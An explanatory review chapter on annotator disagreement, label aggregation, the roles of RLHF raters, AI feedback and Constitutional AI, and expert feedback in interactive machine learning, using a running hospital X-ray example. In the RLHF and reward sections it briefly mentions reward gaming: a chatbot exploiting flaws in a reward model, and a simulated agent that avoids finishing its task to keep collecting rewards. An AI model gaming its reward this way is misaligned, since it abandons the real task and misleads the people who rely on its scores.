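Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition removed none. The labellers with detailed guidelines may not have changed their minds about what is hateful, since they were applying someone else's rule. The argument over what counts as hateful has moved to the writing of the guidelines, and Röttger and colleagues caution that this process can ignore minority views if the people who hold them are not involved.

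People can read a written rule and object to it, which is one clear advantage for oversight. If the hospital's guidelines state that old scarring doesn't count as disease, a radiologist who disagrees knows what to challenge. She has no such rule to challenge when each labeller decides privately.

Descriptive labelling has the usual problems of a survey. A representative spread of opinion requires dozens or even hundreds of labellers per example. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite recruited 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. Most datasets have a handful of labels per example, which is enough to show that labellers disagree but gives little information about opinion in general.

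### What majority labels hide

Two studies from 2026 examined how models behave on examples their labellers disagreed about. Muhumuza and colleagues used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. The researchers trained one language model on the majority labels, one on the distribution of labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 labellers.

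| Trained on | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on a hateful/offensive split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Distribution of labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each labeller separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

All three models had an overall accuracy of about 69 per cent, which conceals the gap. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which treated the majority label as correct even for disputed posts, so a model that predicted the dissenter's label was marked wrong. The confidence figures are more worrying because the model trained on majority labels had fairly high confidence on posts that had divided people. A moderator who relied on its confidence would have had little reason to check those posts.

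Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that projects have to fix the problem when they design the labelling, but they did not test a different labelling scheme. They also averaged the separate outputs for each labeller into one prediction, which partly defeats the purpose of having separate outputs. They hypothesise that developers lose minority views in the same way when they combine raters' preferences between chatbot answers.

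Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, and the labellers disagreed on 34.1 per cent of all comments. Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because the labellers scored at least 95 per cent on hidden test comments with clear answers and repeated their own earlier label 93 per cent of the time. The main models, two small Arabic ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, were wrong on 30 to 45 per cent of contested comments and 9 to 23 per cent of unanimous ones.

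The models also made different kinds of errors, which their average scores didn't show. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and the better of the small models 0.77 on a measure that balances precision and recall across both classes. But 71 to 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, often on religious advice about modest dress, while the small models' errors ran about equally in both directions. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83 to 85 per cent of the time with the two labellers who called more than half of the comments sexist, but 73 per cent of the time with the third, who called 35 per cent sexist. A platform that chose between these models by their scores would also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which labellers' threshold for sexism to enforce.

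A model can be trained on the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label. For the 3–2 film, this makes the best prediction 0.6 rather than 1. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, small models trained on the distribution usually matched the labellers more closely on contested comments but less closely on unanimous ones. No model reliably identified which comments people would dispute, so a platform could not depend on any of them to pick out contested comments for human review.

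Modelling each labeller requires a lot of data per person. Yung and colleagues tried it on a task that involved labelling the links between sentences, with an average of 448 labels from each of 164 crowdworkers. Their best model predicted an individual's label correctly 84 per cent of the time with five categories and 44 per cent with 17. With 17 categories, a model trained on the distribution of labels gave better estimates of how a group would divide.

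### Choosing a jury

Disagreement with the majority sometimes follows demographic lines. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) derived rules from the safety labels of different demographic groups. Most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some examples the majority had labelled safe. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, claims that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Whether it does depends on who does the labelling and what they label. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic differences matter most for socially charged questions and often explain little elsewhere.

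*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system's designer should choose openly whose labels count. The method trains a model to predict how each individual labeller would judge a new comment. The designer then specifies a jury, for instance twelve seats divided equally between men and women and among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly fills the seats with matching labellers, predicts their votes and combines the results. It can also show the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

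Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the labellers behind a large existing dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The new juries changed the classification of 14 per cent of comments. The choice of labellers therefore affects decisions, but the study can't show that the new decisions were better, because there was no neutral answer to compare them with. The jurors never see the comments, since software predicts their votes from their old labels, so they can't object when a prediction is wrong.

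### Whose objection survives

How labels are combined determines which labellers' objections affect the model, and the person who chooses the method is usually not a labeller. Jury learning makes this choice visible to the designer, whereas a project team that uses majority vote may not notice it has made one.

Suppose the two radiologists who called the split film clear were the ones with 90 per cent accuracy. Majority vote would then train the model to flag a lung that is probably healthy. If the hospital also labelled its test films by majority vote, it would count the same flag on a similar film as correct, so its accuracy figures would not reveal the mistake. A reviewer would need all five labels, not just the final one, to see the split and have the film read again.

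Plank therefore urges projects to publish individual labels, even if only for a small part of the data, along with a record of how people produced them. Few projects do this. Bazaid and Zubiaga list five earlier Arabic datasets on sexism and misogyny, and only one of them, a set of 964 tweets, kept the individual labels.

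## What are the people who rate a chatbot's answers asked to do?

Most messages to a chatbot have many acceptable replies, so a labeller can't just enter the correct one. Instead, developers show people two or more replies to the same message and ask which is best. A *rater* is a labeller who judges or compares a language model's outputs. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses raters' choices to train a model to produce outputs that they prefer.

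Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot that explains X-ray reports to patients. A patient asks what "a shadow on the left lung" means. Answer A lists the possible causes, including cancer. Answer B reassures him that many shadows are harmless and suggests waiting for the doctor. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. How the hospital should treat the 40 preferences for B depends on why it asked the raters.

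### How comparisons change a chatbot

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides RLHF into four steps:

1. Raters compare or rank a model's answers.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, the team combines their judgements.
3. The team trains a *reward model*, which learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

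The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) calls "a necessary foundation for reward estimation". It makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores, *r*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function, σ, turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. For the hospital's two answers, the difference that fits a 60–40 split is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Scores of 0.41 and 0 fit as well as 5.41 and 5, because only the difference matters.

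The reward model's scores accurately reflect the split, but the split can still disappear in the fourth step. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score will always give answer A, because B scores lower, even though 40 raters preferred B.

Developers usually soften this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. Suppose the earlier version gave A and B equally often, and the penalty has strength β. The best compromise between the reward and the penalty is then to give A with odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1 the chatbot gives A 60 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.1 it gives A 98 per cent of the time. The penalty is meant to stop the chatbot from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and it preserves a share for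 the minority only as a side effect.

The reward model also has no information about why raters disagreed. Patients may want different things, or the raters may have been guessing. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs from one person, but to save money the team had only one rater judge most comparisons. With one opinion per comparison, the second step has nothing to combine, and nobody can see whether raters would have disagreed.

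### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three models of annotation, each giving a different reason for asking raters. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers facts or community opinions they don't already know. Under *authority*, raters have a say because of whom they represent, whether or not they know more than the designers.

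The hospital might want all three. Raters could apply its policy on how formal the chatbot should sound. Radiologists could judge whether answer A correctly describes the causes of a shadow, and a sample of patients could report whether most patients would find the answer frightening. A representative group of patients could also decide how frank the chatbot should be, and the hospital would then train it to follow their decision.

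Each reason calls for a different set-up:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom to select** | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | A random, representative group |
| **What to ask** | "Which best fits company policy?" | Whether the answer is true, given what the rater knows | Whether most people would find the answer offensive | Whether the system should be able to produce the answer |
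| **How to check the ratings** | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or among raters | Agreement among raters | Not by agreement, because people may really differ | Not by agreement, for the same reason |
| **How to combine them** | One winning answer is usually enough | One winning answer is usually enough | Keep the share who gave each answer | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

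*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, reports that developers typically screened labellers by how well they agreed with one another and with experts. This screening suits the first two columns of the table, but it would spoil a survey of community views, because the people it removes may hold the minority view the survey was meant to find.

Evidence and authority can be combined. Coyne notes that a jury's verdict can carry weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts choose jurors at random. Extension can also include evidence. If the hospital's policy is to say whatever patients find acceptable, raters who apply it have to report patients' views. But authority and extension contradict each other, because a developer can't give people an independent say and then remove those who disagree with its staff.

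### Two early pipelines

InstructGPT and a 2022 assistant from the AI company Anthropic were early, influential uses of RLHF, and their developers treated raters very differently.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The test measured how often candidates agreed with researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a flexible cutoff of 75 per cent. Researchers also graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive requests, and aimed for a score of at least 6 out of 7. Once work began, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

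Coyne classifies this as extension and quotes Ouyang and colleagues' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they write that they were also aligning it to their labellers' preferences and, because customers supplied most of the prompts, to what OpenAI's customers valued. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

It is unclear how much the screening changed the result. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the screened group. But the two models differ so much in quality that comparing them would hardly reveal a subtle difference between the groups' values.

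In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at every turn and chose one. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest reply. Those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers, whose aim was to test a training technique, mostly let workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit".

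The researchers selected workers by the quality and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped to benefit from diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd", so Coyne classifies the project as evidence. But when the researchers identified their most prolific workers, about 20 people, all in the United States, accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the data.

On average, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. That is a poor result if the workers were meant to stand in for the researchers, but if they were meant to show what people like, it shows only that their tastes differed from the researchers'. The ratings were weak evidence about facts, since workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

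Anthropic also discarded information about how strongly people felt. Workers could indicate how much they preferred one answer to the other, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. If the hospital did the same, a patient who slightly preferred A would count as much as one who was terrified by A.

### How a pipeline can work against itself

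Coyne names three ways in which a pipeline can go wrong by mixing incompatible reasons for asking raters.

**Self-defeat** happens when one part of a pipeline undermines another, as when a developer recruits people to report community standards and then drops those who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds minor cases in both projects. OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers but also asked which groups' sensitive topics they could recognise, as though it wanted knowledge the researchers lacked. Anthropic wanted workers' own judgements but kept a Slack channel where, according to Coyne, workers discussed hard cases with the researchers. The second example is doubtful, because Bai and colleagues, in their account of data collection, describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems.

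**Fragmentation** happens when unclear instructions lead raters to answer different questions. One rater follows what she takes to be company policy, another her own conscience, and a third what she thinks most people believe. The reward model then learns from a mixture of all three. Coyne's example is InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that instruction comes from the final evaluations and was accompanied by pages of definitions and rules for trade-offs. Coyne's criticism still partly holds, because for borderline cases the guidance asked which output the rater would rather receive, which is a question about personal taste. Raters also put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

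Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree, though nobody has tested this directly. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset project, reports a case that fits the idea. The researchers and their 70 crowdworkers disagreed about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful request. The researchers blamed their own overly simple criteria, and agreement rose by about 15 per cent after they changed their approach. But agreement would also have risen if the workers had merely learned which answers the researchers wanted.

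**Misattribution** happens when a developer publicly misdescribes its pipeline. Coyne considers it particularly serious because it can hide who is responsible. If the hospital announced that patients had decided how frank its chatbot should be, but had removed every patient who disagreed with its managers, the patients would share the blame for a decision the managers made.

Outsiders often lack the information to catch this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers don't report how often their annotators agreed.

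### Can a rater have authority?

The authority model is the least familiar of the three. In Coyne's account, raters could acquire authority as a kind of "mini-legislature" if they were a random or representative group and the developer had agreed to follow their decisions. Coyne does not claim that a single crowdworker can bind a company.

Coyne uses "authority" to mean only the ability to give someone a reason to act even when that person disagrees. This definition is meant to answer the objection that authority belongs to courts and parents, and that clicking on the better of two replies is too trivial to count. Coyne's answer seems right, since many such small choices can together determine how a chatbot responds to millions of people.

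Another objection is that raters judge whether an answer is harmful or helpful, so they can only give developers reasons to believe something. Coyne replies that many cases are too hard or open-ended to have a correct answer, and that a rater who says which output she prefers need not be reporting a fact. The reply works for the hospital's question about frankness, but not for a question about a drug's dose.

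The most serious objection is that raters can't have independent authority over developers who choose them, write their questions and pay them. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. This shows that such authority is possible, but agencies normally have legal protection that raters lack. A developer can therefore ignore an unwelcome vote, or ask only questions whose answers it can accept.

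Existing projects fall well short of the ideal. Coyne's clearest example is jury learning, but there the designer decides who is on the jury and software votes on the jurors' behalf, so the jury has little authority by Coyne's own conditions.

Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different questions. Extension suits questions of style, because a company may choose its product's tone. Evidence about facts suits questions like the right dose of a drug, and evidence about community views suits questions like whether it is acceptable to quote offensive song lyrics. Authority suits political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should answer when asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that refusing to say raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

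Anthropic's results give some support to keeping qualities separate. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality, although a model trained on both could learn both. Separate pipelines don't settle how much each quality should count in the final score. Coyne says that developers can ask the same three questions about the weights, but somebody still has to decide which kind of question each one is, and at present the developer does.

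### When a model does the rating

In *AI feedback*, a language model, rather than a person, compares the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes this as replacing the probability that people prefer A with an AI judge's probability. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines any gap between the two as bias. If people prefer A with probability 0.60 but the judge prefers it with probability 0.75, the fitted difference in scores rises from 0.41 to 1.10, and the minority's preference for B counts for even less.

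In *Constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developers train it on the revisions. The model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI evaluator uses the principles to pick the better one in each pair. These choices replace raters' comparisons, although the original version used them only for harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

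People's influence thus moves from judging answers to writing principles. Coyne regards the choice of principles as extension, because it expresses the designers' preferences. The model's judgement of whether an answer is "harmful" is a kind of evidence about what the word means, drawn from the text it learned from, and nobody chose the writers of that text to represent anyone.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than crowdworkers' opaque choices. People can also object to a written principle before anyone trains a model on it. But a readable principle is useful for oversight only if the model follows it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how far models follow particular principles in their constitutions.

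The public can supply the principles too. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which members of the public voted on guidelines for a chatbot's behaviour. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. Coyne thinks this is probably a mix of authority and evidence. The voters' authority is incomplete, since the researchers controlled the wording. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out, the process is also a kind of majority rule, so 40 per cent of voters could again get nothing they voted for.

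For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the models are meant to behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. The company chose which changes to make, so the respondents' role was to supply evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* accurately calls such exercises "public feedback mechanisms".

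### Does human feedback still add anything?

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Human or Synthetic?* that, for conversations about general help, a comparison costs $1.30 from a human and about one cent from an AI judge. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI ones. They trained three small language models on each kind of data, using a method that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model.

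At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness, and for none on summarising text. The researchers also tried spending 95 to 99 per cent of the $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data. On average, no mixture beat the better single source. For one model's summaries, the mixtures won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons with a reference answer, while human data alone won 59 per cent and synthetic data alone won 72 per cent.

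These results don't settle whether an AI judge is as good as a human rater. A language model wrote the synthetic conversations as well as labelling them, so the study compares whole datasets rather than labels alone. Another language model scored the results, and it may favour the kind of answers that AI-labelled data encourages. Banerjee and colleagues checked this scorer against two members of their team on 50 comparisons per task. The scorer agreed with the two people 66 to 78 per cent of the time, while they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 60 per cent on summaries.

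An AI judge can predict the average human rating better than a single human rater can. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people assessed 900 chatbot replies, with about five assessments per reply. OpenAI's o3 model had an agreement score of 0.58 with the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters scored 0.32 against the average of the others. An AI judge is therefore useful if the hospital wants to know what a typical patient would think, but it doesn't help find the patients who think differently.

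People may add more when developers choose carefully which comparisons to give them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested ways of deciding whether a person or a model should judge each case. Choosing by the content of the case corrected more of the model's mistakes than choosing by how consistently the model answered, mainly in cultural judgements and preferences between replies. But it also replaced more of the model's correct answers with people's wrong ones. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes spending a limited human budget on selected comparisons and letting AI label the rest. It judges the result by how well the training data represents people with different preferences, which an average win rate would not show.

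### When raters can bind a developer

Under Coyne's three models, a rater's view that the chatbot is wrong carries very different weight. Under extension, the rater's job is to predict the designers' judgement, so the designers have no reason to keep a rating they disagree with. InstructGPT's raters could raise difficult cases in the chat room, but the researchers decided them.

If raters' judgments are treated as evidence, it would be irrational to ignore them, but it can be rational to overrule them. For example, if radiologists tell a hospital that a chatbot's answer misdescribes a condition, the hospital should re-examine the answer, but it may still keep the answer if better evidence supports it.

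Raters can bind the developer only when their role is one of authority, and only as members of a representative group. If the patients' panel votes for the gentler answer B, the hospital is morally obliged to train its chatbot to give B, even if its managers prefer A. The panel can't enforce this obligation without a contract or a law.

Such a panel could still only choose between the answers it was given. If neither A nor B included a telephone number for the patient to call that evening, the panel could not add one by voting.

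## What changes when labellers become partners?

The hospital could turn a labeller into a partner, or collaborator, without hiring anyone new. Five things would be different for the radiologist who labels its films:

| | As an annotator | As a partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Initiative** | Software or the project team picks each film | She can also pick films, question the model's outputs and choose when to take queries |
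| **Expression** | One of the labels on the form | A label, a reason, a rule or a new category |
| **Purpose** | She may not know how the hospital will use the model | She knows, and can judge whether the labels suit that use |
| **Contesting the task** | She can skip a film or leave the job | She can argue for different labels, different data or no model, and the team has to reply |
| **Pay and credit** | The hospital pays her for labelling | It also pays for time spent investigating faults, and records which changes came from her |

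Many arrangements fall between the two columns. The best-known experiments have mostly varied initiative and expression, which are easier to change in a laboratory than contract terms are.

### Shorter rounds

Ordinarily, experts work with a model through engineers. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a team that worked with biochemists to group proteins by structure. The engineers would bring a grouping to a meeting, and the biochemists would object that two proteins didn't belong together or that a group was too small. The engineers then adjusted the settings and came back with another grouping. This was so slow that they wrote software that let people compare many groupings in one sitting.

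*Interactive machine learning* is the general name for this way of working. The model updates immediately after each input, and each update is small and affects only one aspect of the model. People with no technical training can therefore try something, see the effect and try again. In Crayons, a 2003 system, people taught a program to pick out an object such as a hand by brushing over parts of an image. The program showed its new result after every stroke, and most users said they looked for the parts it had got wrong.

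Working with a model as a partner also changes the person. A professional cellist who trained a program to recognise her gestures learned from its outputs that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Some students using the same software changed their goals to match what it could learn. Adjusting goals this way is harmless in music, but a radiologist who did the same might gradually narrow her idea of disease to what the model detects well.

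In *machine teaching*, the person chooses the examples. Suppose the hospital ranks 1,000 films by the size of a shadow, and the radiologist knows the size above which a doctor should investigate. An active learner can halve the possible range with each query, so it needs about ten answers to find the cut-off. The radiologist can specify the cut-off with just two films, the one with the largest shadow to leave alone and the one with the smallest shadow to investigate.

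Real teachers may choose poor examples. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* analyses a scheme in which the teacher and the software both choose examples. Even with a completely unhelpful teacher, the scheme needs at most twice as many labels as active learning alone. The paper also proposes that the software train the teacher by showing her ideal sets of examples for made-up categories.

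### A robot that keeps asking questions

Amershi and colleagues argue that "users are people, not oracles". Much of their evidence about streams of queries comes from an experiment that Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, ran with 24 people and a robot called Simon. Each person taught Simon four concepts made from coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. Simon behaved differently for each concept:

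- It asked nothing and learned from the examples people chose.
- It asked for a particular example after every label.
- It asked only when the person's last example had been uninformative, or when few informative examples remained.
- It asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon asked nothing, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, and on average the group overestimated how much Simon had learned. All three kinds of questioning produced better results and did not differ significantly from each other. People felt least in control when Simon asked questions constantly, and several said they had only a peripheral role. Given a choice between the last two arrangements, two-thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves.

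Amershi and colleagues emphasise that constant questions annoyed people and led some to "turn their brain off". But in the original results, people generally preferred any of the questioning modes to silence, and they answered a larger share of questions when the robot, Simon, asked constantly than when it asked occasionally. One participant found constant questioning "really easy because I didn't have to think". Constant questioning is therefore good for collecting labels but bad for oversight, since a person who has stopped thinking about what the robot has learned is unlikely to notice its errors.

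Practice and the difficulty of the concepts may explain some of the differences in this comparison, because everyone began with the silent robot and each kind of behaviour always went with the same concept.

### What else people want to tell a learner

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students printed emails that a program had sorted into four folders, together with explanations of its choices. The students had no computer-science background. They could write anything on the paper, which the researchers used so that the system wouldn't look finished. The students' comments contained 331 suggestions:

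| Suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| Use different words or other features | 53% |
| Give a feature more or less weight | 12% |
| Read the text differently, for instance by recognising web addresses | 10% |
| Combine features, such as a first and last name | 5% |
| Use relationships, such as the sender being the company's chairman | 4% |
| Other, mostly changes to the learning method | 16% |

Stumpf and colleagues judged that existing methods could absorb roughly half of these. The students disagreed with the program on 28 per cent of its predictions, and they were wrong in about a fifth of those cases. In a follow-up experiment, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) built people's keyword suggestions into the program as they came in. Accuracy improved, but the program's behaviour often swung widely at the beginning, when it had little data.

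People also use limited forms of feedback to give instructions those forms weren't meant to carry. In a study Amershi and colleagues describe, users trained a simulated cook by giving it rewards, and the researchers told them they couldn't direct its next action. They still rewarded objects they wanted it to pick up, such as an empty bowl. Once the researchers changed the software to treat such rewards as guidance, the cook learned significantly better.

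Another problem was that people gave more positive rewards than negative ones. A program that maximises its total reward may then avoid finishing the task, because finishing ends the rewards. This happened with a simulated frog that people were trying to guide to water. People gave the rewards sincerely, but the designers had misunderstood what they meant by them.

Designers can also build robots that ask better questions. Georgia Tech reports that 72 per cent of participants in another study by Cakmak and Thomaz thought a robot's smartest questions were about features, such as whether colour matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the thing it has too little guidance about, such as a laptop on the table, before the person demonstrates a movement.

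### "This model is reading the scanner tag, not the lung"

Suppose the radiologist can now browse films and finds a healthy lung to which the model assigned a 0.95 probability of pneumonia. Active learning had kept confident mistakes like this out of her queue. An overlay highlights the pixels that contributed most to the output, and the brightest patch covers a tag that one scanner prints in the corner. She tells the engineers that the model is relying on the scanner tag rather than the lung.

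*RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for altering real chest X-rays, notes that models can use markers on the films as a shortcut to the diagnosis when the markers reveal where a patient was treated.

She could not have reported the fault by labelling, because every label may already be correct. If the tagged scanner stands on a ward where most patients have pneumonia, 800 of its 1,000 films might be correctly labelled 1, and a model that relies on the tag will get most of them right. Entering 0 for one healthy lung corrects the answer for that film but doesn't explain why the model got it wrong.

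The engineers should first check whether her remark is right, because an explanation can itself mislead. A student in the email study complained that the program relied on a single keyword, but it had used every word in the message. The explanation listed only the strongest words that the message shared with another email. For the X-ray model, the engineers could cover the tag on some films and paste it onto others. If the probability for the healthy lung falls from 0.95 to 0.10 when the tag is covered, the model is relying on the tag.

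**Turning it into a change.** Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, distinguish feedback about particular cases from general feedback like hers. Engineers can use either kind to alter the dataset, the loss, or the set of models that training can choose from:

| What the engineers alter | How they could act on the remark | What could still go wrong |
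|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Blank out the tags, or add copies of films with the tags swapped | The model may recognise the scanner by its contrast instead |
| Loss | Penalise the model for relying on the tag | Someone has to mark the tags and decide how heavy the penalty should be |
| Set of possible models | Allow only models that take the lung area as input | The model can't detect disease outside that area |

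A change to the loss has the general form

$$L' = L + \lambda R$$

where *L* is the old loss, *R* measures how far the model departs from what the expert asked for, and λ sets how much that matters. For the scanner tag, *R* could be

$$R = \sum_i \sum_{j \in T_i} a_{ij}^2$$

Here *T*ᵢ is the set of pixels that make up the tag on film *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of pixel *j* to the prediction. The radiologist's remark has no effect on training if λ is 0, but if λ is very large, the model may become less accurate in order to fit the remark.

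The radiologist doesn't need to understand any of this, but the engineers have to work out what she meant. They might remove the tag and stop there, when she was actually worried that the model had learned which ward patients were on. They should therefore show her the retrained model's outputs, including some for films from other scanners.

Some systems let experts correct a model themselves, with less involvement from engineers. *MEDebiaser* (2025) shows physicians which parts of an image influenced a prediction and lets them correct the model's biases before training resumes. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends similar feedback loops, along with a loss function that favours overlap between the areas a model attends to and those that people have outlined by hand.

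Direct control can be difficult to use. Amershi and colleagues describe a text classifier that let people ask why it had chosen one topic over another. If they disagreed with the weight it gave a word, they could change that weight by dragging a bar on a graph. Most participants significantly improved the classifier's accuracy, but all ran into obstacles. They had trouble choosing among thousands of words, and couldn't see why changing one word altered predictions about seemingly unrelated messages.

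**After deployment.** *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026) describes a way to use a radiologist's feedback without retraining. The model makes a secondary prediction as well as a diagnosis. When the radiologist corrects the secondary prediction, the software adjusts its internal representation of that image to fit the correction and recomputes the diagnosis. This improved accuracy, although the method sometimes relied too heavily on the feedback. It also can't help when the radiologist already agrees with the secondary prediction. According to the paper, products in clinical use are not allowed to retrain on users' feedback. The hospital would therefore have to deal with the scanner tag in a new version of the model.

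### Richer feedback compared with labels

A richer answer can carry more information. Ranking four films by severity selects one of 24 possible orders, which gives up to 4.6 bits, while a yes-or-no label gives at most 1 bit. *Beyond Labels* (2026) shows in theory and in experiments that asking people to rank examples, or pick the best example of a category, reduces the number of answers a model needs. Ranking takes longer than labelling, but the method still saved time on a word-sentiment task when the researchers accounted for how long each query took. The method assumes that one answer doesn't affect the next, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold when people are tired.

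In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts trained robot behaviours for 21 minutes with each of two tools. One tool showed them pairs to compare, and the other let them explore groups of behaviours and choose their own comparisons, although the researchers told them to follow the software's suggestions two-thirds of the time. The exploratory tool produced the better behaviour in seven of the ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, the exploratory one would still do better in seven or more sessions about 17 per cent of the time, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance.

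Giving feedback can also change people's opinion of a system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who gave more interactive feedback in object-detection studies judged the system more negatively, possibly because correcting mistakes makes them memorable. Other researchers have found that giving feedback increases trust.

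So there is reasonable evidence that richer answers can save effort. The tool comparisons provide much less evidence about whether people find faults like the scanner tag, because the researchers measured how well a model learned a task they had already chosen.

### What labellers know and why they may not say it

Labellers look at individual examples that engineers may see only as totals. A radiologist might notice duplicate films, a recurring tag or a category that doesn't fit. She may also find that her own idea of the category is changing. When people in one study labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, their labels matched only 81 per cent of the time on average. The researchers built a tool that let labellers sort pages into their own groups, name the groups and revise them later. The tool gives a project team a record of doubts that a yes-or-no form would not capture.

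Working conditions and task design affect how well people label data, even when they are highly trained specialists. In Assess MS, a project that trained a model to assess multiple sclerosis from short videos, neurologists labelled clips continuously for a whole workday and sometimes two. The clips most useful for training were also among the hardest to label, because they were so alike. The team then let the neurologists arrange clips in order instead of scoring each one, which improved the model's accuracy by 10 per cent.

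How the hospital pays the radiologist and checks her work can also discourage her from speaking up, without forbidding it. If it pays by the film, she earns nothing for the time she spends writing about the scanner tag. If it also checks her work by how often she agrees with colleagues, she has a reason not to use a new category.

Telling people the purpose of their work takes little effort and can lead them to do more of it. In a study of a film-recommendation site, users who learned how their ratings would help the community rated more films than users who didn't. Those who learned how their ratings would help people with similar tastes rated even more. However, the study measured the number of ratings, and a labeller who works harder won't necessarily report more faults.

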